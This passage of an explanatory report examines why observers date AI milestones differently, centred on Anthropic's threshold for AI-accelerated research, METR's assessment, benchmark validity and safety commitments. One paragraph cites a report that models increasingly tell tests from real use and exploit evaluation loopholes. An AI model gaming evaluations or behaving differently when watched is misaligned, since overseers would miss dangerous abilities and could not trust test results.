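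The lack of reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide for long, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI was speeding up a company's private research. METR made the related criticism that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it completely. The staff survey might have been enough to determine whether a model could replace a researcher, but it could not have measured how fast the models were improving.

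Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered February to July and rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated by then. Anthropic had therefore lost its simplest way of showing that a model was below the threshold, as it had with biology in 2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe the research was twice as fast.

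METR could also read a private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Publicly, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

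At 1.97 times the baseline rate, a year brings eleven days' less progress than two years at the baseline rate. No one can measure AI progress that precisely, so the estimate was effectively at the threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

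METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not. Their view deserves more weight than that of outside commentators because they had seen the fullest evidence, but they still found a crossing plausible, so their leaning is far from ruling one out.

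### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or use the company's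 unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

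The interval contains 2, so it neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. On a rough calculation, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is close to one half, if METR chose the right method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their models could hide a real acceleration. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

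The baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's rule requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to an acceleration in late 2025, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that such factors explained that year's speed-up. If progress in the fastest period without significant AI help was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a factor of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.6 under Anthropic's rule.

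### A jump or a steeper slope

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on some index, and one year the company also trains a much larger model, which adds another 14. The gain that year almost doubles to 29 points, but if nothing else changes, it falls back to 15 the next year. This matters under Anthropic's rule because a temporary rise would not suggest that even greater acceleration was coming.

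The real figures are similar to those in the example. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart, and a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit. On this reading, Anthropic's progress had become faster, but the lasting increase was well short of a doubling.

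The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence that progress accelerated beyond a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see just a step at Mythos. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9. Outsiders therefore had a lower estimate until METR published the internal scores, even if they analysed every released model correctly. Both estimates rest on about a year of data, which is a short time for telling a jump from a change of slope.

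### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other explanations remain possible, since a company can also improve by hiring better people or discovering an unusually good method.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, since 80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Anthropic's rule requires the overall rate of progress to double and AI to plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, so AI's own contribution can be below 2. If METR's estimates are right, the condition on AI's share is the easiest to meet.

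The condition about future acceleration depends on forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that in 2027 there will be AI systems that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Before METR's findings, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

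Cotra's argument about easy ideas supports a more cautious forecast. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new rate of progress. Further acceleration requires AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. That may well happen, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge that part of the case.

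The redactions affect the whole assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed, which they did. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could accelerate other developers. That is a real danger if the evidence describes useful research methods. But the AECI trend, which the public can see, is weaker than the case METR says it had.

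Readers have reason to trust METR's account of the missing material, because METR was not paid and criticised Anthropic's report on the same day. However, METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it. Even full publication might therefore have left the date in dispute.

### Three judgments in five days

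On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and had not contributed to the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. That view doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July, because it concerns a date almost four months later, after Anthropic had built better models.

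Whether Cotra was right depends on which half of "observe or expect" one applies. On the AECI data, it was about as likely as not that a doubling had already happened, and less likely if Anthropic's stricter baseline was higher than METR's. Cotra's reading is stronger if expecting a doubling is enough, because a company that estimates its current pace at about 1.9 times the baseline and sees no obstacle to further acceleration could reasonably expect to reach 2.

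In the system card for Mythos 5.2, issued on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Asking whether a model had met the threshold made sense when the threshold concerned a researcher's job, which a model either can or cannot do. The threshold now concerns a rate of progress, which describes a series of models and the company that builds them. One model can help speed up its successors, but its own tests cannot show how quickly those successors will improve.

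The next day, 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document about itself that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended it twice in the following fifteen days, and Zinner compares the three versions.

In the first version, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after the event. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It kept the admission about the past but dropped its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The determination was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress,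 rather than on observations of current models.

The admission makes it harder to date the crossing to November. If Anthropic has overlooked an acceleration before, its pace may have doubled months before anyone at the company concluded that it had. Part of the problem is that much of the evidence lags behind the research, as the filing also mentions. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so a faster trend across several models becomes clear only well after the research behind them sped up.

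Anthropic can avoid this delay by acting on expectations, but then its determination may come before the doubling itself. If its next models improve at only 1.6 times the baseline rate, the forecast will have been wrong, but Anthropic will still have met its threshold in November because it expected a doubling at the time. Because the date records what the company believed, later benchmark results can't overturn it the way they changed METR's estimates for older models.

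Outsiders can check very little of that forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and would publish more, and it plans extra monitoring and security once it meets the threshold.

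Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was also planning to go public later in November, in what could be the largest share sale ever. A company about to go public has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to tell investors that its technology is improving quickly. These reasons don't show that the determination was wrong, but they make the missing forecasts more important, because readers can't treat the announcement alone as disinterested evidence.

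For someone who accepts expectations as evidence, the best-supported date is between 2 November, when Anthropic thought it might be about to meet the threshold, and 10 November, when it announced that it had. Someone who requires an observed doubling can't yet give a firm date. The 1.97 estimate makes July 2026 possible, but the researchers best placed to judge thought the crossing probably had not happened yet.

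### A calculation that outsiders can repeat

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a rule that would let outsiders check such claims. They wanted a common minimum for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a shared way of measuring it. For biological and cyber misuse, they based their approach on expected harm. Automated research has no single path to harm, so they used the rate of AI progress instead. Their procedure is to choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it.

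They applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, using the ECI. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, which as a yearly rate is

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that requires a ratio of at least 5, so Mythos Preview fell well short. With the same starting score and dates, it would have needed a score of about 175.

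The spring ratio of 2.66 is weak evidence that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold long before November, because it compares only two scores, and small changes to either score or to the dates would change it a lot. If Mythos Preview had come out 44 days later with the same score, the ratio would have been exactly 2. If each score had a standard error of two points, the 95% range would run from 1.7 to 3.6.

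Even a precise ratio above 2 would not be enough under Anthropic's rule. The rule concerns the pace of improvement across models, and Mythos Preview might have been a one-off jump. Anthropic also has to compare the rate with its fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, which may have been quicker than 16.4 points a year. Finally, AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, which two scores and two dates cannot show, and the trend must seem likely to lead to more.

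Setting the requirement at 5 makes up for some of these weaknesses, because random error or one unusually large training run is much less likely to produce a fivefold rate than a doubled one. But it also delays the trigger, since a company could make four years' worth of normal progress every year without meeting the requirement. Anterola and colleagues intend it as a minimum, so a company can set a stricter threshold, as Anthropic has. The accuracy of their method also depends on which models it includes, and including Anthropic's unreleased ones raised METR's estimate.

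The harmonised rule has a great advantage: two people with the same scores must reach the same verdict. Anthropic's threshold is closer to the danger it is meant to detect, because it depends on whether AI is driving the acceleration and whether more will follow. But judging this requires evidence from inside the company, and most of the best evidence remains secret. A public rule with a ratio of 5 could serve as a check on the private one, since a company that exceeded that ratio while denying any unusual acceleration would need to explain the discrepancy.

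### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind assessed itself in October 2026 and reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Anthropic's rule requires a developer to consider those explanations before attributing faster progress to AI.

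The steady index is consistent with AI writing most of the lab's code. On Cotra's assumptions, even doubling researchers' productivity would make the models improve only about 20–25% faster, which a company might not notice in the scores of a few models. Most code changes still needed human help, so the productivity gain may have been smaller than the amount of AI-written code suggests.

The head of the lab soon gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International in November 2026, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released newer models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. AI could also have been a major factor in those gains without doubling the pace of progress.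 An index measured over many models is better evidence of when the pace changed than a remark in an interview, but a new index reading would be better than either.

OpenAI chose a goal that resembles Anthropic's old threshold. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The intern goal describes a job a model can do, so OpenAI could meet it without its models improving any faster. The announcement therefore can't show whether OpenAI had crossed a threshold like Anthropic's new one.

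OpenAI's figures from November show that its automated intern performed unevenly across tasks. The agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, double the rate in March. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A human intern can also be good at one kind of work and poor at another, so these results don't refute the claim. However, an observer who expected an intern to be useful across the lab could reasonably give a later date.

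Naam uses the same data to question whether acceleration on benchmarks extends to real research. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company, but it suggests that Anthropic's models could double their rate of improvement on such tasks while improving more slowly at the untidy work that makes up much of a researcher's day. Anthropic's rule refers to capabilities progress as a whole, so the date also depends on how much weight the untidy work is given.

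## Why observers of the same systems give different dates

Rival dates for the same milestone can differ by a few months or by more than seven years. In each of the six disputes, at least one reasonable standard gives no date.

| Milestone | First claimed date | Later or rival dates | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level translation | March 2018 | August 2019, 2024, November 2025, none yet | Who judges, and how much of the text they see |
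| General reasoning | 2019, by the Winograd designers' original standard | December 2024, July 2026, September 2026, December 2026, none yet | Whether passing a test of reasoning shows the ability |
| Expert coding | September 2025 | November 2025, February 2026, April 2026, none yet | Whether contests, small repairs, day-long tasks or a whole job should count |
| Artificial general intelligence | October 2023 | Early 2026, September 2026, none yet | Whether breadth is enough without human-level skill |
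| Help with biological weapons | May 2025, as a precaution | April 2026 ("likely crossed"), none proven | Whether failing to rule out a threshold counts as crossing it |
| AI-accelerated AI research | November 2026 | July 2026, none yet | Whether expecting a doubling is enough |

### What produces the disagreement

AGI is the clearest case of one term having different definitions. A system that can discuss any subject meets a definition based on breadth, but it may fall well short of one that also requires a skilled adult's performance. Surveys give an idea of how much the wording matters. Sarma and colleagues cite one in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Automation also depends on how fast the economy adopts the machines, but rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to 15 years even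 if the definition stays the same. The biological case also depends on a definition, because some readers count a failure to rule out the ability as a crossing and others want proof of the ability.

Translation is the clearest example of how the human baseline affects a date. When professionals judged whole articles for accuracy, Microsoft's system tied with one agency's translation and lost to another's. Costa recommends that anyone publishing a human baseline describe the participants' expertise, give them the same tools and time as the machine, report how much their results varied, and list any exclusions. Instead, people commonly treat one old score as a fixed measure of human ability.

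The date assigned to expert coding depends heavily on whether a model has to succeed reliably or only about half the time. On METR's figures, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when models can complete tasks that take people eight hours by 10 to 14 months.

A change in elicitation raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7% to 99.9%, after the software around the model began preserving its reasoning. Even a well-equipped tester can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently under test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

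Unequal access to evidence matters most for the threshold of AI-accelerated research. Outsiders had to date its crossing without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the plainest example of observers having a stake in the date, since OpenAI would have gained from an early date for AGI and Microsoft from a late one. A stake is a reason to check an observer's verdict, but not enough to reject it. The same observer can also have incentives in both directions. A company that announces that AI is speeding up its research may attract investors, but it also takes on extra safeguards.

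More evidence would settle only some of these disagreements. If two people differ because one has seen a better-equipped test or a private data set, they may converge once both have seen it. If they have chosen different definitions, baselines or success rates, they can agree on every result and still give different dates. People sometimes disagree even when they share both the definition and the evidence, as did the METR and Anthropic researchers who had read the same confidential figures.

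### How a scoring rule can create a jump

One observer can get two dates from the same set of answers by scoring them differently. This issue arose in the debate about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. If abilities really appear this suddenly, a threshold is crossed on a sharp date, with little warning.

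Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of the jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they instead counted the wrong digits in arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family, they found that the models improved smoothly with size. They also set many more problems and found that even the small models got a few completely right, which a short test had been too coarse to detect.

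A hypothetical 20-step task shows how this happens. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then finishes the task with probability p²⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to show that a model finishes tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a success rate s. The last column of the table gives this length for a 50% success rate.

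| Year | Accuracy per step | 20-step tasks finished | Task length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% | 3.1 steps |
| 2 | 85% | 3.9% | 4.3 steps |
| 3 | 90% | 12.2% | 6.6 steps |
| 4 | 95% | 35.8% | 13.5 steps |
| 5 | 99% | 81.8% | 69.0 steps |

Someone who counts correct steps sees steady gains of four or five points a year, while someone who counts finished tasks sees almost no progress for two years and a jump of 46 points in the last year. The models reach 90% of steps correct in year 3, when they still fail at seven tasks out of eight. If the threshold is finishing half of all tasks, they don't cross it until year 5.

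Both measures are valid. An employer who can use only finished jobs has good reason to count them, and for that employer the jump is real. A forecaster should track accuracy per step, because it was improving all along and the jump follows from it by arithmetic. Real models don't fit the formula exactly, however. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

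Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing. When they scored LaMDA by how much probability it gave to the right option, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

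Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully explained away emergence, and later experiments partly support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same kind of graded scoring to two multiple-choice exams and still found that performance began to improve only once a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

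In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers from which training starts. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained distinct under a graded score, so the gap between them was not just a product of the scoring. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, so there was no particular size at which the ability appeared. A developer who trains one model at each size will therefore see a jump at whichever size a run first happens to succeed.

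*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same randomness within training. The researchers studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a small open model. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, but at a different point in each run, and never in some of the smaller models. It appeared as the model learned which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model from just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

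All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and may not apply to them. If it does, a crossing date depends partly on luck, because a company that trained the same design twice could get the ability in one run and not the other.

### One correct answer, or sixteen

The difference between succeeding once and succeeding dependably is large even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four variants right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

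The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and 29.4 points on 16 attempts. The last column below shows what each model would have scored if its mistakes had fallen at random across all the questions.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 | All 16 if mistakes were random |
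|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than the random figures because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A user can learn to avoid the first kind of failure but cannot predict the second. With a pass mark of 90%, 12 of the 18 models pass on a single attempt, and only GPT-6.2 Astra passes on all 16.

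People scored 90.8% on a single attempt at the first question in each family. Nobody tested them for consistency, but their score on that stricter measure could hardly have been higher than 90.8%, since getting all 16 right includes getting the first one right. If the variants are about as hard for people as the originals, GPT-6.2 Astra already matches the typical person on both measures.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between people and models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which lowers the models' scores. They then dropped questions that fewer than three in four people had solved, which raises people's scores. People scored 80.3% before those questions were dropped. Because the questions were selected this way, the test doesn't show how often a model fails at ordinary requests.

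It also shows that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. An observer who tests mostly logic will date human-level reliability earlier than one who tests mostly pictures.

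### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

A date taken from a benchmark can be no more reliable than the benchmark. Researchers have begun to study benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, explains that if a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or even misleading.

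*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks adapted from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). If scores on a reasoning benchmark correlated more with scores on a trivia quiz than with scores on other reasoning benchmarks, the day a model first scored 90% on it would be a poor date for the arrival of reasoning.

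Ordinary defects are also common. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined for saturation, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or contamination. Those 40 were saturated more often than the other 20, but the flaws may not be the cause. The flawed benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9, so people had more time to find their faults and developers had more time to train for them.

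Keeping the questions secret did not seem to protect a benchmark from saturation, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to say much. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, because a longer test can separate models whose scores are close. Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. An observer who mistakes stagnation for saturation may announce that machines have mastered a task when they have only stopped improving at it for a while. The researchers left human baselines out of their definition of saturation because these are often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

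Costa audited the public records behind AI forecasts, covering 62 systems up to August 2026, to see whether they can support the dates that people draw from them. To predict abilities from computing power, a forecaster needs measures of both for the same system, but only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. No compute estimate was available for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a METR horizon.

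The evidence also comes from very few sources. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single METR programme. METR had measured 26 of the systems at two success rates, which would account for all 52. Costa calculates that the whole record is equivalent to about 1.85 equally represented sources. Several forecasters may therefore agree on a date because they all used METR's numbers, and when METR corrects a mistake, their dates all change together. Costa does not blame METR for this. Nobody else has run a comparable programme for long enough to check METR's results.

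Replacing one version of a test with another can also distort the trend. For seven systems that METR measured with both its old and its new tasks, a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment would see an acceleration caused by the change of tasks. Seven systems give only a rough conversion (the plausible range runs from almost exactly 2 to 2.6), and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems. The exact shares apply only to the 62 systems, which are a selection rather than a complete set.

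### Testing the charge of moving the goalposts

Many people who think AGI has already arrived accuse the doubters of moving the goalposts. The complaint dates back at least to 1979, when Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think* that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. This became known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed it by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, no machine could ever be intelligent, so there would never be a milestone to date.

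Scientific American cites Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability that once seemed uniquely human. Hofstadter did this himself with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat every human at chess, and that such a program might get bored with the game. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that chess had turned out not to require thought.

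Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind, even though the change looks like an example of the AI effect. In 1979 he guessed that a machine able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to do much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, so his guess was wrong, and it was reasonable for him to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

Three checks help to separate a fair revision from a convenient one:

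- Did anyone state the new requirement before a machine met the old one?
- Did machines that passed the old test then fail at something that passing was supposed to predict?
- Do the people in the human comparison group meet the new requirement themselves?

The second check should count for most. An early warning shows good faith, but a late objection can still be correct, as Hofstadter's was.

The new requirement for translation was that machines should match professionals on whole articles as well as on single sentences. Academics added this requirement after Microsoft's claim, so the revision does poorly on the first check. It does very well on the second, because parity was supposed to mean that a machine's work was as good as a translator's, yet professionals who read entire articles preferred the human version. Human translators also meet the new requirement, since a competent one uses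 the same name for an app throughout a six-sentence passage. The revision was fair, and machines proved able to satisfy it. When they began to win under the stricter rules in 2025, the competition's organisers reported it.

For general reasoning, the ARC Prize foundation replaced its first set of puzzles with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, after o3 had scored above 85%. The foundation partly passes the first check because it had warned earlier that the test was not final proof of general intelligence. People could solve all of the new puzzles, but the released version of o3 scored at most 3%. That is good evidence that success on the first set did not predict much, though it is not quite conclusive because the released model was weaker than the one that had scored above 85%. The move to ARC-AGI-2 therefore passes reasonably well.

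The same verdict does not yet apply to the foundation's plan to test for invention next, because nobody has shown that most people can do the new tasks.

Observers can also lower a requirement, as the organisers of the 2014 Turing test did when they used Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The same checks apply, but the second is reversed. Someone who lowers a requirement should show that systems which meet the new one can do what the original was supposed to guarantee.

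Some designers announce in advance that their standard will rise, so raising it later is not bad faith. Kelly and colleagues, for example, call the reliability floor "a moving target" and expect it to eventually include difficult mathematics and coding. But a claim that a system met such a standard gives a usable date only if it includes which year's version of the test the system passed.

### Can a crossing have no date?

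Disputes about dates are common in the history of science, and some may have no answer. In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn used the discovery of oxygen as an example. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the main constituents of air, but he still had mistaken ideas about what it was. Carl Wilhelm Scheele had probably prepared it before either of them but published later.

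Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing takes time, because people have to recognise both that it exists and what it is. Historians can date the discovery of oxygen to between about 1774 and 1777, but Kuhn thought that naming an exact day would be arbitrary, because the date depends on the concept of oxygen, which chemists were still working out.

In December 2024, observers agreed that an AI system had solved puzzles that earlier systems could not. They disagreed about whether this counted as general reasoning, and their idea of general reasoning changed as they argued. The meaning of human parity in translation also changed. In early 2018 it meant a tie with human translators on isolated sentences, but by the end of that year it meant something more demanding.

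The comparison is limited because Kuhn was writing about when people came to know something. In AI, that corresponds to determining that a threshold was crossed, not to the crossing itself. Once people have fixed the test, the cut-off, the human baseline and the elicitation, some model was the first to qualify, even if nobody knows which. When METR revised its time horizons, GPT-5 replaced Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model past three hours, and it makes sense to call the earlier answer wrong.

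Kuhn made an exception for discoveries that theory had predicted, such as the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table. These are much easier to date because chemists knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it. A score of 85% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles is a similar milestone, and apart from the question of cost, few people dispute when o3 reached it. AGI is more like oxygen, because its critics and defenders are still deciding what the term covers. Until they do, anyone dating AGI can honestly give only a range of years, with the definition that produces each end.

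Vague wording has the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's biological threshold in 2025 required a model to "significantly help" a novice. Even after a perfect trial with thousands of participants, careful readers would disagree about whether some models' help was significant, because there would be no further fact for a better experiment to find.

Even with perfect definitions and complete data, observers could not date the threshold for AI-accelerated research to an exact day. It concerns how much models improve over a year, which cannot be measured at a single moment. Observers could date the same doubling to early 2026 or to the start of 2027, depending on whether they use the beginning, middle or end of the fast year.

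## What disputed dates mean for safety commitments

A commitment triggered by a capability threshold is a promise that if a model can do X, its developer will do Y. Sixteen AI companies signed a set of such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that people with very different expectations about AI can support these commitments, because nobody has to act until a model meets the condition. The commitments depend on accurate testing, so people who disagree about when a model crossed a threshold may also disagree about whether a company broke its promise.

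A complete promise has five parts:

- a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon
- a test that stands for it, with a cut-off
- a judge who decides whether the model has met the cut-off
- a deadline for acting on that decision
- a response, such as filters, tighter security or a halt to training

Companies tend to specify the capability and the response but leave the rest vague. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and link their assessments to decisions about development or release. But Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check their conclusions. They report, based on METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, that nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

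### What a wrong date costs

Suppose a company promises to install filters within 30 days of determining that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its model crosses the threshold on 1 March, its testers report this on 1 May, and a committee debates the report until 1 July before agreeing. The filters go live on 31 July. The company has kept its promise, but the public has used an unprotected model for five months. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the lack of protection would have been permanent, because people who have copied a model can remove its safeguards.

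A false alarm also does harm. Filters block legitimate biologists, a postponed release may send customers to a less careful rival, and staff who have seen two needless alarms will take the third less seriously.

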